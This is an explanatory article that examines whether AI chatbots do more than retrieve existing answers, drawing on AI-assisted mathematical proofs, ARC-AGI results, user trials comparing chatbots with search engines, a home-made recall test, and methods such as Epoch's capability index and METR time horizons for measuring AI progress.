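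Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports the first corrections. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated one paper's argument and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The withdrawn and revised manuscripts are about 2 percent of the total, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read hundreds of research papers in a day. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and the rest are much less certain.

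OpenAI may have published only its successes. Bloom's list is a better check because OpenAI didn't choose the problems on it, and Bloom had fixed it in August, before OpenAI decided what to publish. By October 29, Epoch AI had counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release.

On October 26, OpenAI claimed three further results, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long computers need to solve certain problems. Two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 will help examine the disproof, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Another of the three is a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Proving this is the first half of another Millennium problem.

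Five outside physicists accepted the Yang–Mills proof on November 10. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they checked whether the roughly one million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had not released the written proof when Mint published its report, so other mathematicians couldn't look for ideas in it or trace where they came from.

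On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude toward a simpler version of the problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, was 98 or 99 percent sure that the proof was correct.

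Lean can confirm that code proves a given statement, but people must confirm that the statement matches the real problem. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists have certified the Riemann proof, but the newspaper's other article found no report of an outside check on the statement. Alpöge and Buckmaster also claimed a Navier–Stokes breakdown without any outside force, but that proof depends on a numerical certificate they hadn't yet released. Both claims are too recent to be strong evidence, and the Riemann proof would be a joint achievement even if it holds up.

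### An enzyme and a shared secret

In biology, it is harder to tell what a system already knew. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. A research group in Copenhagen objected, saying that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

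Laboratory experiments can confirm that an enzyme works, but not who first had the idea. If the Copenhagen group is right, Claude may have repeated its findings, extended them or reached the same conclusion independently. Telling these apart would require knowing what the group told Claude, when, and whether any of that reached the system behind Anthropic's announcement. Without such a record, the enzyme is weak evidence either way on whether chatbots do more than retrieve existing answers.

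### Games without instructions

Another way to keep answers out of the training text is to invent the problems, as François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests do. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs the tests. Each task in ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from task to task and require hardly any factual knowledge. The foundation kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two tries, and it withholds the ones it uses for official scores. Leading models scored in the single digits when the test came out, but by early 2026 the best ones solved most of the tasks. Developers can generate similar grid puzzles for training, so a high score may partly reflect practice.

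ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small games without instructions. The player must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. People can solve all the games. The best model scored 0.5 percent at first, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent in September, as the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

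On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a different harness. The foundation got 62.7 percent with its Standard harness, which doesn't favor any company's model, and the higher score with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. These features control which parts of a long history stay in the model's input. This matters in a game of many moves, because if something the model learned early on drops out of its input, the model has to discover it again.

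ARC Prize uses the 62.7 percent score to compare Astra with other models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, a system with abilities as broad as a person's. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. Astra and OpenAI's software together achieved the 99.9 percent score, but better management of notes can't supply the rules of a game the system has never seen, so even this score is hard to explain as retrieval.

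### Patience and published pieces

Skeptics can accept nearly all these results and still reasonably argue that the models are combining pieces already in print. In mathematics and games, a program can check whether an answer is right, so a developer can let a model try huge numbers of combinations and keep whatever works. Scientific American makes this case about one of Astra's results, whose key step joined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. The magazine credits the model with superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces but sees no profound intellectual leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

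The Yang–Mills proof fits this description well. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He expects the second half of the problem, which has no comparable earlier work to build on, to take much longer.

The reliance on automatic checking limits how far we can generalize from these successes. Medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean, so a model that proves theorems may be much less reliable there. But a checker only rejects bad proofs, and the model still has to come up with a good one. If a proof depends on 30 choices, each with ten plausible options, there are 10^30 combinations. Even if each combination took only one token, the 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would cover about one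 in eight billion billion of them. More computation therefore helps only if the model can pick out promising ideas.

Some of the solutions also took little searching. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, once for $47. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had proved one of Astra's ten results in their ordinary chat windows, which don't run 10,000 agents. By then people knew that a model could solve the problem, which is itself a valuable hint.

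The best test of the objection about published pieces is the unit-distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points is placed on a plane. Erdős found an arrangement with slightly more such pairs than a simple grid gives, and in 1946 he conjectured that nobody could do better. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that most experts agreed with him for eight decades. The model OpenAI gave the conjecture to was an internal one trained for general reasoning.

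According to Quanta Magazine, the disproof used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to this problem. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. Bloom had criticized using his list to measure AI, because many of the problems that models solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. He makes an exception for this result and two others, which he and Adamczewski call "a watershed moment". OpenAI disclosed little about how the model found the disproof, so this was a less controlled experiment than Epoch's test, but the mathematical interest of the result is hard to dispute.

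The other branch of mathematics was also already in print, and Adamczewski and Bloom admit that the novelty of a proof is hard to measure, since a small change that everyone had missed may solve even a famous problem. But mathematicians also build proofs from published ideas. If joining two fields to refute a conjecture that specialists believed for 80 years counts as retrieval, then so does much human research. The retrieval claim would then no longer imply that a chatbot can only find, blend and reword existing answers. Chollet's later account, in which a model combines stored programs for a new task, fits these results much better, as does the expectation of Farrell and colleagues that models could connect distant parts of human knowledge.

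People posed every mathematical problem described here. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, often finds it much harder to work out what the key intermediate results should be than to prove them. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems, and a test built from those questions can't show whether a model could have come up with them.

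## How does a chatbot compare with a search engine in practice?

Most people ask chatbots everyday questions, such as which car to buy or whether a symptom needs a doctor, and a search engine can help with those too. Several research groups have run trials that gave some people a chatbot and others a search engine, then compared how well they did. The results depend on how people use the tools as well as on what the software can do.

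### Quick choices and unnoticed errors

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people in the United States to make five choices, each between two sport utility vehicles for a delivery business. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length, so every choice had a right answer. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the others used GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to act as a search engine for facts about cars.

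The GPT-3.5 group took about 1.6 minutes per choice, and the search group took 3.4. The two groups did about equally well on the first four choices, with the GPT-3.5 group choosing correctly 95.3 percent of the time and the search group 92.3 percent. For the fifth choice, the researchers included a car whose cargo space GPT-3.5 tended to get wrong, because it gave the figure with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Only 47 percent of the GPT-3.5 group chose correctly, compared with 93 percent of the search group.

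Of the 51 people using GPT-3.5, 30 asked only one question about that last pair, and all 30 followed the answer. That answer was wrong for 23 of them, most of whom had pasted the task's instructions into the tool. The 11 people who asked four or more questions got correct figures and made the right choice, so the model could often give the right figure when people split up the problem. Afterwards, the GPT-3.5 group rated their tool's results no less reliable than the search group rated theirs.

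In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool. For some of them, it marked numbers in red when the model had given them a probability of 50 percent or less. On the difficult choice, 26 percent of people without the markings were right, compared with 53 to 58 percent of those who had them. The researchers had set up the test so that the marked numbers were exactly the wrong ones, so the markings would probably work less well in an ordinary chatbot. A current chatbot with live search would also be more likely to find the right cargo space. But better models won't necessarily change users' habit of accepting the first answer.

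A trial led by the Oxford Internet Institute tested people's medical decisions using ten cases that its researchers prepared with doctors. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) reports that people who asked AI about symptoms made no better decisions about their health than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search.

### Why a strong model may not help its user

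By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on some written biology tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such models would help beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked alone on a series of tasks. About half could use the web, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

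Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Because so few people succeeded, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. Chatbots could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Still, someone who had seen the models' scores on written tests might have expected a much clearer benefit.

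A written test gives the model a complete question and grades its answer. A user has to work out what to ask, mention the facts that matter, notice wrong answers and act on good ones. In an invented example, a model gives good advice 95 percent of the time when it has a full description of the problem, users supply that description 60 percent of the time, and they follow good advice correctly 80 percent of the time. They would succeed this way only 46 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8). A model that scores 95 percent alone can therefore leave its users no better off than people with a search engine.

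Some skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups in the biology trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any chatbot. Over the course of the trial, people with chatbots became less convinced that the chatbots were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

Even a perfect chatbot can hardly improve accuracy on other tasks, which people already do well with search. Search users in the car experiment chose correctly more than nine times out of ten, though a chatbot could still save them time.

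### Learning from answers and from pages

Emily Bender thinks chatbots would be a bad way to find information even if they were always right. In her example, someone searches for a medical question and gets links to a university medical center, WebMD, the television doctor Dr. Oz and a forum. By comparing these sources, the searcher learns which to trust, and may realize that the original question was the wrong one. The forum also offers contact with people who have similar problems. A chatbot that returns a single answer removes these opportunities. Bender accepts that commercial search engines have serious faults, but she doesn't think chatbots fix them.

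Part of this argument is testable. If comparing sources teaches people something, search users should learn more than chatbot users, even when both see the same facts. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search*, ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. Across the experiments, people who had learned from a language model generally spent less time learning and wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts. Readers, who didn't know which tool the writers had used, found that advice less helpful.

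To test whether ChatGPT had simply shown people a narrower range of facts, Melumad and Yun gave 1,979 people identical facts, either as a set of linked websites or as one summary, and the difference remained. It also remained when both groups used Google and only one saw its AI-written overview. In a further version, which Shiri Melumad describes in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (2025), the summary came with live web links, but participants had little motivation to open them after reading it. Bender had predicted this a year earlier, writing that a summary discourages people from reading the documents behind it.

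However, the quality of the advice participants wrote depended on their effort as well as their knowledge. Hedrih (2026) points out in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* that the participants were paid volunteers whose reward didn't depend on the quality of their advice. They may have known more than they bothered to write down.

*Learning by Chatting?* (Mittal, Blodgett and Liao, 2026) describes a smaller trial that used a knowledge test instead. Participants spent eight days learning about nutrition with either ChatGPT or Google without its AI overviews. The ChatGPT group averaged 11.62 points on the final test and the Google group 12.86. If the two tools really had the same effect, there would be a 6.9% chance of a result at least this favorable to Google (a one-sided p-value of 0.069). Counting equally extreme results in either direction would double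 that to about 14%. Only 14 of the 40 people in the ChatGPT group and 21 of the 40 in the Google group finished the trial, so the scores are weak evidence.

The participants' diaries are more informative because they describe how people used the two tools differently. About a third of the ChatGPT entries began with a narrow personal question, such as how much protein someone of a given height and weight should eat, compared with 4 percent of the Google entries. ChatGPT users often got a finished meal plan or grocery list, while Google users nearly always noted general principles. People described checking information in 7 of 98 ChatGPT entries and 31 of 140 Google entries. Nobody in the ChatGPT group wrote about choosing information by how credible its source was, which is the skill Bender worries about.

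*Althea* (2026) found a larger difference among people judging whether claims were true. Those who had used a chatbot were the most confident at first, but on a later test they got about 58 percent right, compared with 77.1 percent for people who had searched for themselves and 49.3 percent for a control group.

One recent trial found no clear difference between a chatbot and a search engine. In *Search or Chat?* (Yu and Karatoprak Ersen, 2026), 194 people researched an old debate, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, with either a search engine or GPT-5 mini, a small 2025 model. They listed arguments before and after their research. The chatbot group added an average of 2.77 new arguments and the search group 2.58, and the two groups explained their opinions equally well.

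Differences in how long people spent researching may partly explain why the results disagree with Melumad and Yun's. In *Search or Chat?*, chatbot users spent about eight minutes and search users five and a half, whereas in the earlier experiments chatbot users stopped sooner. A person who reads one summary and leaves probably learns less than one who keeps asking questions. The debates in *Search or Chat?* were also so familiar that neither tool had much to add, and the trial was only large enough to detect a moderate difference.

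On balance, people seem to learn less when a chatbot replaces reading they would otherwise have done. The newest model named in any of these trials is GPT-5 mini, and much better models have come out since. That improvement matters a good deal for errors like the one about cargo space but less for learning, because people would still skip the reading even if the summary were flawless.

### What search still does better

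Information scientists distinguish several reasons for searching, and Hersh uses them to explain why he still goes to a search engine first. Someone may want a single fact, background on a subject, everything published about it, or one document whose title they half remember. A chatbot's answer can be enough for the single fact, but it's a poor substitute for the document, because the person wants the original.

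The same applies to exact quotations. Models store few books word for word, so a chatbot without live search usually reconstructs a quotation and may change a few words without any sign of the change. Recent events are an even clearer case, because without search the chatbot has only its weights, which contain nothing from after the training text ends.

Live search helps with all of these, but a chatbot's summary may not match the pages it cites. According to Popular Science's *Why you shouldn't trust everything you find in an AI web search*, a May 2026 study of tens of thousands of queries found that the cited pages did not support 11 percent of Google's AI overviews. If errors occur independently, someone who reads five overviews has a 44 percent chance of seeing at least one unsupported overview (1 − 0.89⁵). An unsupported statement may still be true, but a reader who doesn't open the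 links can't tell.

Popular Science also describes a March 2026 study in which 71.4 percent of the sources GPT-5 cited were reliable according to a media fact-checking database. An answer that cites an unreliable source can still be correct. Search engines list unreliable pages too, a problem that Hersh says nobody ever really solved, but their users can at least skip results that look doubtful.

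Older tests of health questions gave worse results. In February 2025, researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek), according to BMJ Future Health (2026). CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that experts rated 49.6 percent of the answers as problematic, which works out to 124 of 250. The researchers chose subjects where misinformation is common, such as vaccines, stem cells and athletic performance, so the figure is not an error rate for everyday questions. They also didn't put the same questions to people using a search engine, who might have done badly too.

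### A test you can run yourself

In most of these trials, a patient search user could have found what the task required on existing pages. Such trials are useful for choosing a tool, but they can't show whether a chatbot does more than retrieve information. A reader can test that in a few evenings with 40 pairs of problems.

The chatbot's web search and its memory of earlier conversations should be off, and each problem should start in a new chat. If an answer lists web sources, search is still on and the attempt doesn't count. Whether the chatbot may run code should be decided in advance and stay the same throughout.

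Each pair consists of a well-known problem and a matched variant. The locker puzzle is a suitable original. In it, 100 students walk past 100 closed lockers. The first student changes every locker, opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open. The second changes every second locker, the third every third, and so on. A locker changes once for each divisor of its number, and only square numbers have an odd number of divisors, so the ten lockers with square numbers end up open. In the variant, 150 students pass 150 lockers that all start open, and the question is how many end up closed. The same reasoning gives 12. If the chatbot answers 10, it has probably repeated the answer to the original.

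A model that remembers the method will also solve the variant, so the test needs about ten more problems written from scratch. They could involve scheduling an imaginary club's matches under odd restrictions, or scoring a card game with made-up rules. Each needs an answer that you can check by counting or with a short program. It helps to search the web for each problem first, in case somebody has published it. It's best not to post the problems afterwards or reuse them on later models, because some companies train on users' conversations.

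Because a chatbot's answers vary, a tester can give it each problem five times and count the problem as solved if at least three answers are right. Repeating the problems makes each result steadier, but the sample is still 40 pairs, not 200, because attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. Treating them as separate evidence would make the result look far more certain than it is.

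Suppose the 40 pairs come out like this:

| | Variant solved | Variant failed |
|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 20 | 12 |
| Original failed | 2 | 6 |

The chatbot solved 32 originals and 22 variants, a gap of 25 percentage points. To find out whether chance could easily explain the gap, ignore the 26 pairs in which it solved both problems or neither, since they don't favor either version. That leaves 14. If the originals and variants were equally hard for the chatbot, each of the 14 would be like a coin toss, equally likely to fall either way. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2, in either direction:

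p = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) ÷ 2¹⁴ = 212 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 0.013

The numbers in parentheses are how many ways none, one or two of the 14 tosses can go against the majority. Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference, and this one is well below that threshold.

With a split of 9 to 2, there are only 11 informative pairs:

p = 2 × (1 + 11 + 55) ÷ 2¹¹ = 134 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 0.07

The gap is still 17.5 points, but chance is now a more plausible explanation. The chatbot may still be relying on recall, because 40 pairs can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that when the chatbot solves only one problem in a pair, there is an 80 percent chance that it's the original. With 14 such pairs, a split of 12 to 2 or more would occur only about 45 percent of the time, and 11 to 3 wouldn't be statistically significant (p ≈ 0.06). A reader with an unclear result should write more pairs, choosing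 the number beforehand instead of stopping as soon as the p-value looks good.

A person with a search engine then tries the same problems, with perhaps 15 minutes for each. The person adds "-ai" to every query to hide Google's AI overviews, as Mittal and colleagues' participants did. Many of the originals will take a minute, because the solutions are online. For the new problems, the person can find at most a method and has to do the rest. Somebody can also try a sample of the pairs without any tools, to check that the variants aren't harder than the originals.

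| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The chatbot solves clearly more originals than variants, and people find the two equally hard | Some of its correct answers came from recall of those particular problems |
| Its wrong answers to variants often match the originals' answers | Strong evidence of recall, even if the p-value is above 0.05 |
| It solves most of both, with little difference | Remembered answers explain little of its success, though it may be applying remembered methods |
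| It solves new problems that the person with a search engine can't | It adds something that access to web pages doesn't provide |
| It and the person solve the same new problems | It can do the part that a searcher has to do alone, at least for problems of this difficulty |
| It fails new problems that the person solves | It depends on familiar material, as the retrieval claim predicts, or is weak at this kind of problem |

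The test can't reveal a gap if the problems are so easy that the chatbot solves all of them or so hard that it solves none. Trying a few practice problems first can help identify a level at which it sometimes fails. The result applies only to that chatbot, with those settings and that kind of problem, so a model that does well on problems about lockers and card games may still invent a quotation.

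## How could a plateau be told from continued progress?

Whether AI progress will soon stall is a separate question from whether chatbots only retrieve information. A "stall" could mean a slowdown, in which capability keeps growing at a lower rate, or a plateau, in which it nearly stops growing. If progress slowed to half its pace, gains that used to take two years would take four, whereas in a plateau most of those gains would never happen.

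People can also disagree about a slowdown because one looks at absolute gains and another at growth rates. Suppose the longest task a model can usually complete goes from one hour to two, then four, then eight, with four months between measurements. If the next two results are 12 and 16 hours, the gain is still four hours per step, but the growth rate has dropped from 100 percent to 50 and then 33. One commentator could truthfully report steady progress and another a sharp slowdown. Researchers usually track the growth rate for task lengths, often as a doubling time. On an index with equal steps, they track points per year.

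### One scale for many tests

Researchers normally compare models on benchmarks, which are standard tests with a fixed set of problems. According to Epoch AI, these tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many short-lived tests into one long scale. It uses 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate how capable each model is and how difficult each test is, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. Epoch AI now publishes an updated version of the scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

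The index relies on this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, the original version of Chollet's grid puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning programs, has a slope of 0.08. The first two rows below are Epoch's, and the others follow from the formula.

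| Model's ECI | Expected score on ARC-AGI | Expected score on WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 25% | 39% |
| 150 | 72% | 59% |
| 160 | 96% | 76% |
| 170 | 99% | 88% |

Capability rises by ten points with each row, but the ARC-AGI score rises by 47 percentage points, then 24, then 3. Someone who followed only that test would conclude that progress had almost stopped. Scores can also level off below 100 percent if the test contains errors. OpenAI found faulty marking in about 16 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so a model that wrote only correct fixes might score only about 84 percent.

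An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The scale has no maximum, and a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the other main measure, the time horizon. Linear growth in the ECI can therefore reflect the same progress as exponential growth in the time horizon.

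The scores are estimates and may shift when Epoch AI adds new results. For the leading models of mid-2026, the 90 percent interval was about six points wide, or roughly five months of progress at the pace Epoch had measured since September 2024. Faults in the tests also affect the index. For example, developers can train models specifically for them. A single score also doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test with images.

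Saturation can eventually affect the index too. Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 percent, after adjustment for guessing. If a new model scored above 90 percent on nearly every test, it would have no ECI until someone wrote harder ones.

### Hours of human work

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures AI capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. They found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

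Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR arrives at this number. It has 228 tasks, most of them in programming. Software engineers attempt each one, typically about four times in all, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29 percent of the tasks it had too few valid times and used an expert's value instead. Each model then attempts the tasks several times, and a program marks the results. METR fits a curve to the model's probability of success, p, on a task that takes people t minutes:

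log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂ t

At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is the value of t at which log₂ t = a ÷ b. In an invented example with a = 4.8 and b = 0.6, log₂ t is 8 and the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. On the same curve, the model has a 77 percent chance of completing a task of about one hour and a 23 percent chance of completing one of 17 hours.

A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, since METR ignores how long the model takes. It also doesn't mean that the model could replace an employee for half a day, because the tasks are self-contained and a program can mark the results, unlike much office work.

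Equal multiples on this scale aren't always equal steps in ability. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI models, they found that tasks taking between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty changes with length for tasks that take weeks. If it rises unusually steeply there, the horizon could grow more slowly even if ability kept improving at the same pace. In the range METR had covered by May 2026, the problem was mostly confined to part of the scale. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted estimated ability directly, after rescaling, they got nearly the same curve as METR.

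### Why early data fit both curves

An exponential curve grows by the same percentage in each period and never stops. An S-curve starts the same way, then bends and flattens out below a ceiling. The usual S-curve, the logistic, can be written next to the exponential that matches its beginning:

S-curve = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

exponential = K × e^(r(t − t₀))

K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the time when the S-curve reaches half its ceiling. If f is the fraction of the ceiling that the S-curve has reached, dividing the second line by the first gives:

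exponential ÷ S-curve = 1 ÷ (1 − f)

The S-curve's growth rate at that point is r × (1 − f). The table applies both formulas to a time horizon that at first doubles every four months.

| Fraction of ceiling reached | Months since 10% | Exponential is too high by a factor of | Growth rate, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.11 | 90% |
| 25% | 6 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 50% | 13 | 2 | 50% |
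| 75% | 19 | 4 | 25% |
| 90% | 25 | 10 | 10% |

At a tenth of the ceiling, the two curves differ by only 11 percent, far less than the error in any time-horizon estimate. A little over a year later, growth has fallen to half its original rate. In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart, because an analyst who fits an exponential will refit it to the latest data.

The S-curve's absolute gains are largest at the halfway point, when its percentage growth rate has already halved. A record gain in hours could therefore come just two years before a plateau. But a good fit to an S-curve in the early data isn't evidence of a ceiling, since an exponential would fit nearly as well.

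### How long a slowdown can hide

Even an abrupt change of pace takes time to show up. Suppose the doubling time for the best model's time horizon suddenly lengthens from four months to eight. After m months, the old path would be ahead of the new one by a factor of 2^(m/4) ÷ 2^(m/8), or 2^(m/8). If growth stopped completely, the old path would be ahead by a factor of 2^(m/4).

| Months after the change | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months | No growth | Old path ahead of slowdown by | Old path ahead of plateau by |
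|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 hours | 13 hours | 10 hours | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 6 | 28 hours | 17 hours | 10 hours | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 12 | 80 hours | 28 hours | 10 hours | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 24 | 640 hours | 80 hours | 10 hours | 8 times | 64 times |

METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of 2.5 either side of about 22 hours. With errors of that size, one measurement couldn't reveal the slowdown until the slowed and unslowed paths differed by a factor of 2.5, which would take nearly 11 months. A complete halt would show up in about half that time.

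Measuring four models instead of one, all about six months after the change, would reduce the uncertainty from a factor of 2.5 to about 1.6 if their errors were independent. That would be just enough to notice a gap of 1.7. The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because the models all attempt the same long tasks.

Some errors matter less for a trend than for a single value. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, because an error that stretches all horizons equally doesn't change their growth rate. The doubling time could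 change more if METR had recruited stronger engineers for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

Task length also limits what the test can show. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's tasks ran up to about 30 hours, while the two paths in the example reach 80 and 28 hours after a year. By then the test has hardly any tasks hard enough to tell the models apart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, which should make a change of pace easier to see.

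Software can also monitor a trend and raise an alarm when its slope changes. Ho and colleagues tested this with simulated scores in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. Under moderate noise, their method detected the change within two to three months, but it raised an alarm in 38 percent of the simulations where nothing had changed. If the pace really changes in one period out of five and the method catches nine in ten of those changes, 100 periods would produce 18 correct alarms and about 30 false ones, so most alarms would be wrong. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. They simulated only accelerations, but a slowdown should be at least as hard to detect, because leading models set new records less often when they improve more slowly.

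Progress is also harder for outsiders to judge because companies don't release every model they build. In November 2026, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which is wide even with a year of data and access to unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks someone who saw only the public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) A slowdown could be hidden in the same way, and a decision to withhold strong models could look like a slowdown.

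### Eight curves and four measures

A curve with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any past data, so a better test is how well it predicts data that weren't used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applied this test in April to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, with the score y as a function of time t.

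| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Can differ between the two kinds of model |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet at a break | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
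| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line already means exponential growth. An exponential curve on that scale would mean that the doubling time kept shrinking.

For the ECI, Epoch fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error in predicting later ones. It then added the remaining observations one at a time, refitting the curves after each. The main criterion, which Epoch chose in advance, was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch also dropped observations to check whether a different curve would then predict best. It prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases, and reached the same broad conclusions.

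Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't determine an exact growth rate. Epoch also notes that other changes happened in the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, so written reasoning may not be the only cause of the acceleration.

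On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted progress best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated on this setting in recent reinforcement learning, which may explain the difference. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, a short period for comparison.

Epoch warns that the three measures that show acceleration are concentrated in mathematics and programming. Both fields suit reinforcement learning with checked answers, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up. The three results also aren't independent, because the ECI already includes mathematics tests.

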